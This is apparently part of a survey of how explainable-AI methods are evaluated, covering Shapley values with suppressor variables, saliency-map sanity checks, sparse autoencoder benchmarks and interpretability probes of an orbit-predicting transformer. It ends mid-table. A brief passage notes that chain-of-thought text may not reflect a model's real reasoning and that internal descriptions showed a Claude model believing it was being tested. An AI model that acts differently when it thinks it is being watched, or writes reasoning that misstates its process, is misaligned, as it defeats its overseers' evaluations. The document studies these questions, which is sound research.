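The interventional values match the model's arithmetic, since the model computes 3 − 2 and the features get 3 and −2. But two of the three outputs used to calculate the 3 come from inputs that never occur, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always differ by exactly 1. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that such impossible combinations can make attributions misleading when features are highly correlated. In its study, however, the analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that samples each missing feature separately, which makes impossible combinations even more common.

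The observational values describe how much information each feature gives about the answer. At (3, 2), $x_1$ alone determines the answer, so $x_2$ adds nothing. At (1, 0), both answers are equally likely given $x_1$ alone, and $x_2$ determines which one it is, so the two features share the credit. The model performs the same subtraction at both points, but the observational values do not show this.

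Neither version consistently gives the suppressor zero. Each of them gives $x_2$ some credit in four of the six possible cases.

### The case for following the data

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this the statistical association property and regard it as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. In the example, both kinds of Shapley value violate it because they credit $x_2$, which is independent of $y$.

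Their argument is based on the conclusions people draw from explanations. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model subtracts the level that is typical for the patient's age. A doctor who sees that age was important to the model may wrongly conclude that the disease depends on age, or may already know that it doesn't and reject a good model. Similarly, a hiring model may put weight on an applicant's sex to remove its influence from another feature, and an attribution score would not distinguish this from discrimination.

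*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out which methods have this problem in a version of the example with Gaussian noise. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, counterfactual explanations and both kinds of Shapley value assign importance to the suppressor. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's, so looking only at the top-ranked features does not filter it out.

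The Pattern method, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. In the numerical example, the output is $y$, so $x_1$ gets $\mathrm{Cov}(y + d, y) = 1$ and $x_2$ gets $\mathrm{Cov}(d, y) = 0$.

Methods score better on common faithfulness tests when they credit suppressors. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 67%, so a map that gives $x_2$ no credit looks unfaithful. Wilming and colleagues see this as a flaw in the tests. Someone who wants to know what the model computes would consider this result correct, because the model uses $x_2$.

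### A benchmark with a known distractor

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) builds a larger version from 8-by-8-pixel images covered in correlated noise. The class determines the brightness of two blobs, at the upper left and lower left. A random distractor, unrelated to the class, appears at the upper left and upper right. A classifier can therefore use the upper right corner to remove the distractor from the upper left.

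They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on 800 images from each dataset. At the highest strength, the classifiers were almost perfect. They scored maps mainly by the probability that a map ranks a randomly chosen informative pixel above an uninformative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

LIME and two methods that shuffle a feature's values levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP (a widely used approximation of Shapley values) and layer-wise relevance propagation did moderately well. Pattern and three related methods came close to 1 at the highest signal strength. Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, assigned more importance to the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left, which contains only the signal.

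A model need not use every informative pixel, so Wilming and colleagues also measured precision among the highest-scoring pixels. Leaving out some informative pixels hardly affects this measure. The ranking of the methods was similar.

Pattern's success is not surprising, because the benchmark defines the correct pixels as those associated with the class, and Pattern measures association with the output of a nearly perfect classifier. Related methods for neural networks produced maps for single images that closely matched their average map and barely resembled the image. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the statistics of the whole training set dominate these maps. If so, the maps do little to explain why the model classified a particular image as it did.

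### The case for following the model

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a feature of an object in the world from the number fed into the algorithm to represent it. The input numbers cause the algorithm's output, regardless of how the features affect each other in the world. To find out how much one number matters, a researcher should therefore change it without changing the others, which leads to interventional Shapley values.

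Their example is a model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ where both features are 0 or 1 and $x_2$ is always a copy of $x_1$. At (1, 1) the output is ½ above its average. Interventional values assign all of this difference to $x_1$, while observational values assign ¼ to each feature, because knowing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Pattern also credits both equally. This is the reverse of the suppressor case, because $x_2$ carries information about the answer but the model doesn't use it.

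Observational values also cannot distinguish models that agree on every input that can occur in the data. In the suppressor example, a model that outputs only the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ gives the same answer as $x_1 - x_2$ in all six cases, so the two models have identical observational values. At (3, 2), however, the interventional values are (3, −2) for $x_1 - x_2$ and (4/3, −1/3) for the sign model. Someone who expects the model to receive unusual inputs needs to know about this difference, but someone who only wants to understand the existing data does not.

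*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates attributions from the inputs and predictions alone, for cases where nobody outside a company can run its model. Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, so the method cannot recover the actual model's values. They aim to describe the data instead.

Much of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a feature. Changing only $x_2$ changes the output of $x_1 - x_2$. If the interference in the room gets stronger, however, both electrode readings change equally and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues emphasise that the output of such a model is statistically independent of the suppressor. They also argue that the same weights can mean something different on other data, where the features are independent and the model combines separate pieces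 of evidence.

These are good reasons not to treat importance as evidence about the world, but the model still needs $x_2$. A developer who removes $x_2$ because an explanation gives it zero importance will lose a third of the model's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of the features the model uses, for instance to remove the rest. They conclude that no single explanation can serve every purpose.

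### Credit risk and gene discovery

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application. In their first example, a bank has refused a loan and the applicant wants to know what to change. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a lending site, to predict default. For each applicant, they ranked the features by each kind of Shapley value, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking.

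This result was almost inevitable because, for a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the score changes when the feature is set to its average. The experiment does confirm that interventional values answer the applicant's question about the model. They do not show how to become less likely to default, because changing a suppressor may change the prediction without changing the real risk.

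For biological discovery, the model is only a way to learn about nature. Chen and colleagues took gene activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of 40 genes, chosen at random from 1,000, plus noise. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did at each position in the ranking, because observational values spread credit across each correlated group.

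Choosing a different model had much the same effect. An Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, worked about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop.

The simulation does not show how observational values behave with suppressors, because the noise in the drug response was independent and no other gene could help cancel it. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, observational values assign importance to a feature unrelated to the target. Being "true to the data" in this sense is therefore a weaker requirement than the one Haufe and colleagues propose.

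Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by rewriting the model in terms of independent factors. In the example, these are $u = x_1 - x_2$ and $d$, so the model becomes $f = u$ and both kinds of Shapley value give all the credit to $u$. This works because the factors are known. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing correlations from the data automatically reduces the credit given to suppressors. However, there are many ways to combine the features into uncorrelated ones, and most of them still mix $y$ with $d$.

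### Using causal knowledge

Martin and Haufe (2026) show in *cc-Shapley* that observational Shapley values can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. In their example, a doctor tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. Simulated glucose is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 133 is typical of a diabetic patient who ate 20 units or a healthy one who ate 120. For a given reading, diabetes is therefore less likely if the patient ate more carbohydrates, so the Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective.

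Their alternative uses a diagram of what causes what. When it measures the importance of one feature, it treats the others as if someone had set their values in the real world. This breaks the misleading link between breakfast and diabetes, so carbohydrates get zero importance. Interventional Shapley values are instead computed by changing the model's inputs.

If $x_2$ is the source of the noise in $x_1$, the method gives the scores (1, 0) at the input (3, 2) and (½, 0) at the input (1, 0). The suppressor $x_2$ scores zero at both inputs, but at (1, 0) the scores add up to only ½, while the model's output is 1. The method also needs a correct causal diagram, which data alone generally cannot provide.

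### Maps that follow neither

The dispute assumes that attribution methods respond mainly to the model or to the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption with photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. In one version of the dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so the watermark was uncorrelated with the animal but could act as a suppressor where it covered part of the picture. A third version had no watermarks.

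The networks trained on the uneven version relied on the watermark. The probability that they ranked a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on test photographs similar to their training photographs, but 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both kinds of test photograph.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark. When the watermark was present, the marked area typically received about twice the average importance, whichever version of the training data the network had learned from. The watermark's presence explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method. Whether the watermark was informative or balanced in the training data explained only 2% to 3%.

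A high score for the balanced watermark is not necessarily wrong, because a network may use those pixels to subtract the watermark. But one group of networks treated the watermark as evidence for a dog and the other had no reason to, and the maps for the two groups were hardly different. Reversing the colour scale, so that dark pixels had high numbers, left the classification results about the same, but two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Clark and colleagues conclude that visually prominent features receive high importance scores largely regardless of what the network has learned. They tested one standard type of convolutional network with default settings, so the effect may be weaker with other networks or settings.

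### Naming the standard

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings of "irrelevant" that people in this dispute tend to mix. The table applies them to the suppressor and to the copied feature in Janzing and colleagues' example. It assumes that the target in that example equals $x_1$ and that changing the copy does not affect the target.

| Standard | Question about $x_2$ | Suppressor | Copy |
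|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Does changing only this input change the model's output? | Yes | No |
| Marginal | Does it carry information about the target by itself? | No | Yes |
| Conditional | Does it add information once $x_1$ is known? | Yes | No |
| Risk-based | Does the best achievable error rise without it? | Yes | No |
| Causal | Does changing it in the world change the target? | No | No |

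Raskutti and colleagues argue that researchers should not compare methods in a benchmark unless the methods target the same notion. The same applies to checking an explanation against a known regularity. In the planted-feature benchmarks, the mask marks where the classes differ, which is the marginal standard. Altering the input and observing the output applies the functional standard. For a network that subtracts one electrode from another, an accurate map of the computation would fail the check against the mask and pass the check against the output. A researcher who reports only that the explanation failed leaves out which standard it failed to meet.

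Reporting both whether a feature affects the model's output and whether it is associated with the target is more informative than reporting only one. A feature that affects the output but has no association with the target may be a suppressor. A feature with an association but no effect carries information that the model ignores. The results can still be ambiguous because, as Martin and Haufe point out, some features matter only jointly. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent coin tosses worth 1 or −1, and the target is their product. Neither toss is associated with the target, so testing the features one at a time would make both look like suppressors, although together they determine the target.

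## Convincing explanations of random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its explanations should look different from those of a trained network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

In the first test, the researcher replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting at the output, and computes a new saliency map after each step. If the map hardly changes, the method does not show what the network learned.

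In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 7 might be labelled 2, and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess the labels of new pictures. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the method does not show how the pictures relate to their labels.

### The outline of a bird

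Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and clothes. These are the results for the main methods:

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Derivative of the class score | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Weights the last convolutional layer's activity by its gradients | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at every ReLU on the way back | Map barely changes |
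| Guided Grad-CAM | Product of the previous two | Map barely changes |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Multiply a gradient by the input | Outline remains, but signs change |

In one photograph of a junco, a small bird, the integrated gradients map still showed the bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores. When they included the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

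"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no trained model, yet its pictures closely resembled the guided backpropagation maps. People expect a bird classifier to rely on the bird's shape, so a drawing of the bird's edges looks like a good explanation.

The outlines appear partly because multiplying by the input gives a score of zero to the black background around a handwritten digit, as it does to the zero crossings of a sine wave.

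Convolution can also make explanations of random networks look convincing. For example, an untrained network might compute $\sum_t \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_t - x_{t+1})$, where 2 and −1 are random weights, on a recording that steps up from 1 to 5, $x = (\dots,1,1,1,5,5,5,\dots)$. In the flat parts every ReLU is active, so each sample has a derivative of 2 − 1 = 1. At the step, $2 \cdot 1 - 5$ is negative, so the ReLU is inactive. This gives the last low sample a derivative of −1 and the first high sample a derivative of 2. The gradient is therefore $(\dots,1,1,-1,2,1,1,\dots)$, which marks the edge although the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues derive the same effect for images and suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

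### Criticisms of the test

The first dispute was about the signs of the scores. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply by two of the inventors of integrated gradients, who showed that the method passes the sanity check if the comparison keeps the signs. This agrees with the correlations Adebayo and colleagues reported. But many heat maps show only the size of each score, and a person looking at one would still see the bird.

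Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, measured the effect of multiplying saliency scores by the input. Without this step, the structural similarity between the maps before and after randomising the network fell by almost half. In a text classifier, randomisation changed the maps with or without the multiplication. Each word enters the classifier as a long list of numbers, and adding up the scores for those numbers lets positive and negative values cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend computing maps both ways to see how much of the pattern comes from the input.

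Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. A picture from the digit dataset contains only a digit. A random convolutional network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too. The two networks' saliency maps can then agree even if the method describes both networks correctly.

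To test this, they designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore part of the picture. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Both networks were 99% accurate. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object for the trained networks and produced visibly different maps for the random ones, so it passed the test.

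These experiments show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, but not that it is informative for ordinary photographs, where its maps may look much the same with or without training. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that a failed test does not show that a method is insensitive to weights in general, because the network's inductive bias may be strong enough to produce map-like pictures for some tasks.

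Binder and colleagues criticise randomising layers from the output down because this leaves the lower layers intact at first. If these layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the randomised layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should give the grass a low score before and after randomisation.

Highly active neurons also tend to stay influential when weights are random. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every neuron in the first group is at least five times as active as any in the second. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group's matches or exceeds it at most about 6% of the time. Some architectures also have skip connections, which carry activity past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs and maps stayed largely the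 same.

They also show that noise gets excellent scores. The test often uses the structural similarity index, which compares small patches of two maps $A$ and $B$. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. For two unrelated maps the covariance is zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A fake method that ignores the network and draws new random noise each time would therefore pass. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do so well.

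In a different test, Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients, which reversed the ranking from the randomisation test. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, which some of the team had helped to invent, also outperformed those two methods. Perturbation tests like this one can also be wrong, as the handcrafted networks in AttributionLab showed, so this result does not settle which ranking is right.

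Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to detect whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Their point about intact lower layers doesn't apply to guided backpropagation in the original experiments, where the maps looked the same even after every layer had random weights.

Researchers have since tried to repair the test. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version that reduces noise by averaging and another that replaces the similarity score with the increase in the map's complexity after full randomisation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the original procedure but drops the structural similarity index because of the problems Binder and colleagues found.

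A recent study of crop diseases shows why the criticisms matter in practice. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested two methods on 40 pictures from apple classes. One of them, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over noisy copies of a picture. The table gives the rank correlation between the original and the new maps:

| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
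| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The study concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because much of its map comes from simple image structure rather than from what the classifier learned. But the correlation fell sharply once the middle layers were randomized. SmoothGrad may therefore have shown features that those layers had learned, as Binder and colleagues would expect.

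### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem inside language models. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more features than it has neurons, with each feature as a direction in the space of possible activity. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions:

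1. An encoder turns the model's activity $x$ into a long list of numbers, $z = f(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}})$. The function $f$ sets most of them to zero.
2. A decoder rebuilds the activity as $\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b^{\text{dec}}$, where $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$.
3. In the standard version, training minimises $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|$. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once.
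4. A person or a language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "legal terminology".

The training objective doesn't require the autoencoder to learn the features the model uses. Suppose the true features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the autoencoder has learned (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). When both true features are active, the activity is (1, 1), and the autoencoder reconstructs it exactly by giving each learned direction a weight of about 0.71. When only the first feature is active, the best reconstruction is (0.64, 0.48), which still recovers 64% of the squared length.

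### Do sparse autoencoders beat random ones?

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right features. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated artificial activity by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 features and used about 20 at once, to match the data.

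When all the features were equally common, three of the four architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The features in this test were independent, whereas real features tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and TopK again did best on a separate benchmark that includes correlations.

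Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. For real activity, Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary autoencoders with three versions that were partly random:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, which largely determine what activates each feature. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
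- The soft-frozen decoder may adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these on the activity of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, as it processed 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Each autoencoder had 73,728 features and used about 160 at a time.

To measure interpretability, they picked 200 features at random and had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. A second language model read the description and predicted which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts activated it, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen version. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, but some of them had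 sensible descriptions too.

The probing test finds the single feature that best indicates a concept, such as positive sentiment or a programming language, and measures how well that feature classifies new texts. The editing test changes a fact inside the model. For example, it replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language of Parisians. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at keeping the others unchanged.

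| BatchTopK autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that partly random autoencoders match trained ones on these benchmarks, and that a good score therefore does not show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. Among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, which can inflate the probing score.

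"Match" is too strong for some of these results, because the headline comparison uses whichever random version did best on each test, and no single version did best on all of them. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons between trained and partly random versions, across three layers in two language models. The trained versions were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

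An edit that does nothing gets an editing score of 0.5, because it scores 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. One frozen decoder that failed to reconstruct anything scored 0.485. The frozen decoder's 0.55 in the table is therefore weak, whereas the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73 is a real success.

But the soft-frozen decoder is not very random. If a starting direction $d$ is at right angles to a true feature $f$, the autoencoder may still move it to $0.8d + 0.6f$, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $f$. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature will almost never lie within the permitted distance of a starting direction, but a direction can still move part of the way towards one. They also tried a stricter minimum similarity of 0.95 to the starting direction, which reduces the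 possible similarity to $f$ in this example to about 0.31. The editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so the scores do not seem to depend much on the extra freedom.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the probing test with the best five features, since defenders of sparse autoencoders could object that a concept may be spread over several features, which would make testing one at a time unfair. The trained versions were 3% to 8% better than the best random ones, which they consider a small advantage. They add that researchers usually label and edit features individually, so a defence based on groups of features would undermine the main use of the method. They present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not a verdict against sparse autoencoders. An architecture that clearly beat the partly random versions would provide better evidence.

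Korznikov and colleagues also cite Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), who randomised the language model instead of the autoencoder and still found features in it. Such a model has learned nothing, but it still receives real text, and different words produce different activity in it. A feature that responds consistently to one word may therefore reflect only the text.

### When saliency maps help people

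An imperfect explanation can still be useful, so researchers have also tested whether people perform better with one. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared people who saw the maps with people who did not. Of those 47 studies, 55% found a benefit, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can find different effects in different conditions.

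The task mattered most:

| Task | Effect of saliency maps |
|---|---|
| Detecting a bias or fault in the model | Usually helpful |
| Learning to distinguish similar categories, with maps as feedback | Helpful |
| Understanding why the model confuses two similar classes | Not helpful |
| Classifying everyday pictures | No convincing benefit |
| Classifying medical or sonar images, as an expert | Usually not helpful |

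A saliency map shows where the important pixels are, so it helps when knowing their location is enough to answer the question. For example, it can reveal that a classifier relies on the background. It helps much less when a classifier confuses two species of fox, because the map looks almost the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Maps also did not help people estimate someone's exact age from a face, because people already knew where to look but not how to turn wrinkles into a number.

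The maps often increased people's trust without improving their decisions. In several studies, people who saw a map were more likely to agree with the model even when it was wrong. In one study of medical images, the maps led experts to diagnose disease in healthy patients. In another, people agreed more with the model's uncertain predictions and less with its confident ones, the opposite of what a useful explanation should do.

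Müller also describes how saliency maps can encourage confirmation bias. In interviews, AI developers tended to assume that highlighted features were relevant when the model was right and irrelevant when it was wrong. Some stopped looking for other faults after finding an apparent one in a few pictures. In another study, people shown saliency maps could not always tell whether a classifier was using the object in the picture or a caption printed on it.

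The evidence is limited because most participants were laypeople and only about half of the studies reported statistical analyses. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, so the review does not cover newer work. Its main finding is still useful for checking explanations. Scores for how faithfully a map describes a model usually did not predict how well people performed with the map, so neither a test with users nor a test of the model can replace the other.

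### Explanations in words

Explanations in ordinary language are easier to read than heat maps, but they carry a similar risk. Like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a language model learns from human writing to give fluent reasons, whether or not they describe how it reached its answer. The same problem affects chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that people mistake such text for a report on the process because training taught the model to produce the two together.

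Their main example is the natural language autoencoder, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026. It replaces the list of numbers in a sparse autoencoder with English. One copy of the language model turns its internal activity into a short description, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activity is close to the original. The descriptions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variance in three of Anthropic's Claude models.

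Šekrst and Geld object that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activity. If the first copy always wrote "the user is angry" when the input was in French, the second copy could learn this code and rebuild the activity for French text perfectly, although the description would be false. The reconstruction score does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are fluent because training starts from summaries written by Claude and then penalises the first copy for drifting from that style.

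They argue that a check must be able to refute a wrong explanation, much as Mayo requires of a severe test. Their example is a Claude model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers suspected that it first identified the state as Texas. When they suppressed the model's internal feature for Texas and activated the one for California, it answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the explanation had been wrong, this change should not have had the predicted effect.

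Anthropic's researchers also used interventions to support the descriptions from their natural language autoencoders. In one case, the description of the model's activity at the end of a line of verse mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activity from both versions and added the difference to the model's activity. The model then ended the next line with "mouse" about half the time.

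Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection, but not that they show every word of the description to be right. For example, some descriptions stated that the model believed it was being tested, and they changed as expected when the prompts were made more realistic. But they would have changed in the same way if the activity represented only how artificial the prompt looked. To tell these two possibilities apart, a researcher would need prompts that look artificial but are clearly not tests, or prompts that look realistic but clearly are.

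### What a reader's judgement can establish

People are the right judges of whether an explanation is understandable. An accurate description that nobody can follow is useless to a doctor or a developer. Researchers can also measure understanding, for instance by asking people to predict what the model will do with new inputs. In two studies that Müller reviewed, saliency maps helped people learn to predict which of two similar kinds of leaf a classifier would choose. Correct predictions are stronger evidence of understanding than a high rating for clarity, because someone with a wrong idea of the classifier would usually make wrong predictions.

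A plausible explanation can also suggest where to look. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes switched languages, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. This led the researchers to examine the training data, where they found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers. The description was only a lead, but the faulty data showed that it was a useful one.

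## Planetary orbits: has the model learned the known law?

A correct explanation of a model can show a law only if the model uses that law. When the data obey the law exactly and the model predicts them almost perfectly, it is tempting to take this for granted. The history of astronomy suggests caution. In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His ellipses predicted the planets' positions very accurately, but they did not explain why planets move this way. Isaac Newton later derived them from a force between the planet and the sun,

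$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict orbits and tested whether it had got as far as Newton.

### The inductive bias probe

Their test looks at a trained model's inductive bias when it learns something new from a few examples. A model that has learned Newton's laws should prefer functions of the quantities in those laws. The test has five steps:

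1. List the quantities that determine everything else according to the law. Together they are called the state. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets in which the label depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means continuing its training with the new labels.
4. Use every copy to predict labels for the same new inputs.
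5. Check whether the copies treat two inputs alike when their states are alike.

A simple case is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each move is "left", "right" or "stay". The sequences "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. For each dataset, the experimenter tosses a coin for every position to decide its label. If the dataset contains no example from position 3, either label is acceptable for it. But a learner that predicts from position alone must give both sequences the same label.

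Vafa and colleagues score this with two numbers. R-IB measures how consistently the copies agree on inputs with the same state, and D-IB measures how well they distinguish inputs with different states. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Neither is enough alone:

| Learner | Agreement, same position | Agreement, different positions | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the position | 100% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
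| Gives every sequence the same label | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for every sequence | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |

Orbits have continuous states, so two of them are rarely identical. The probe then measures how far apart the predictions for two inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ are, averaged over the datasets $D$:

$$\Delta(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\big(\hat m_D(x_i) - \hat m_D(x_j)\big)^2\Big],$$

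where $\hat m_D$ is the copy fine-tuned on $D$. Vafa and colleagues compute the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state as its input. Plotting the model's values against the oracle's gives a 45-degree line if the two extrapolate in the same way.

### Good orbits, bad forces

The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system with up to ten planets. Each sequence listed the coordinates of the sun and planets every week or every six months. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word.

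The transformer predicted held-out orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting a hundred steps ahead.

For the probe, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, labeling each example with a linear function of its state. The results were far from the 45-degree line. The fine-tuned copies often gave similar answers for orbits whose states were far apart, and gave different answers for orbits whose states nearly matched.

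They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. On the planets of our solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training labels, the predicted arrows were poor. For a larger test, they used about 10,000 simulated solar systems and looked for a formula that described the predicted strength of the force. This technique, symbolic regression, searches through combinations of basic operations for a formula that is both short and accurate. The search could use addition, multiplication, reciprocals, sines, cosines and exponentials, so Newton's law was well within its range. They ran it on five random samples of the predictions, which they call galaxies:

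| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | $m_1 m_2 / r^2$ |
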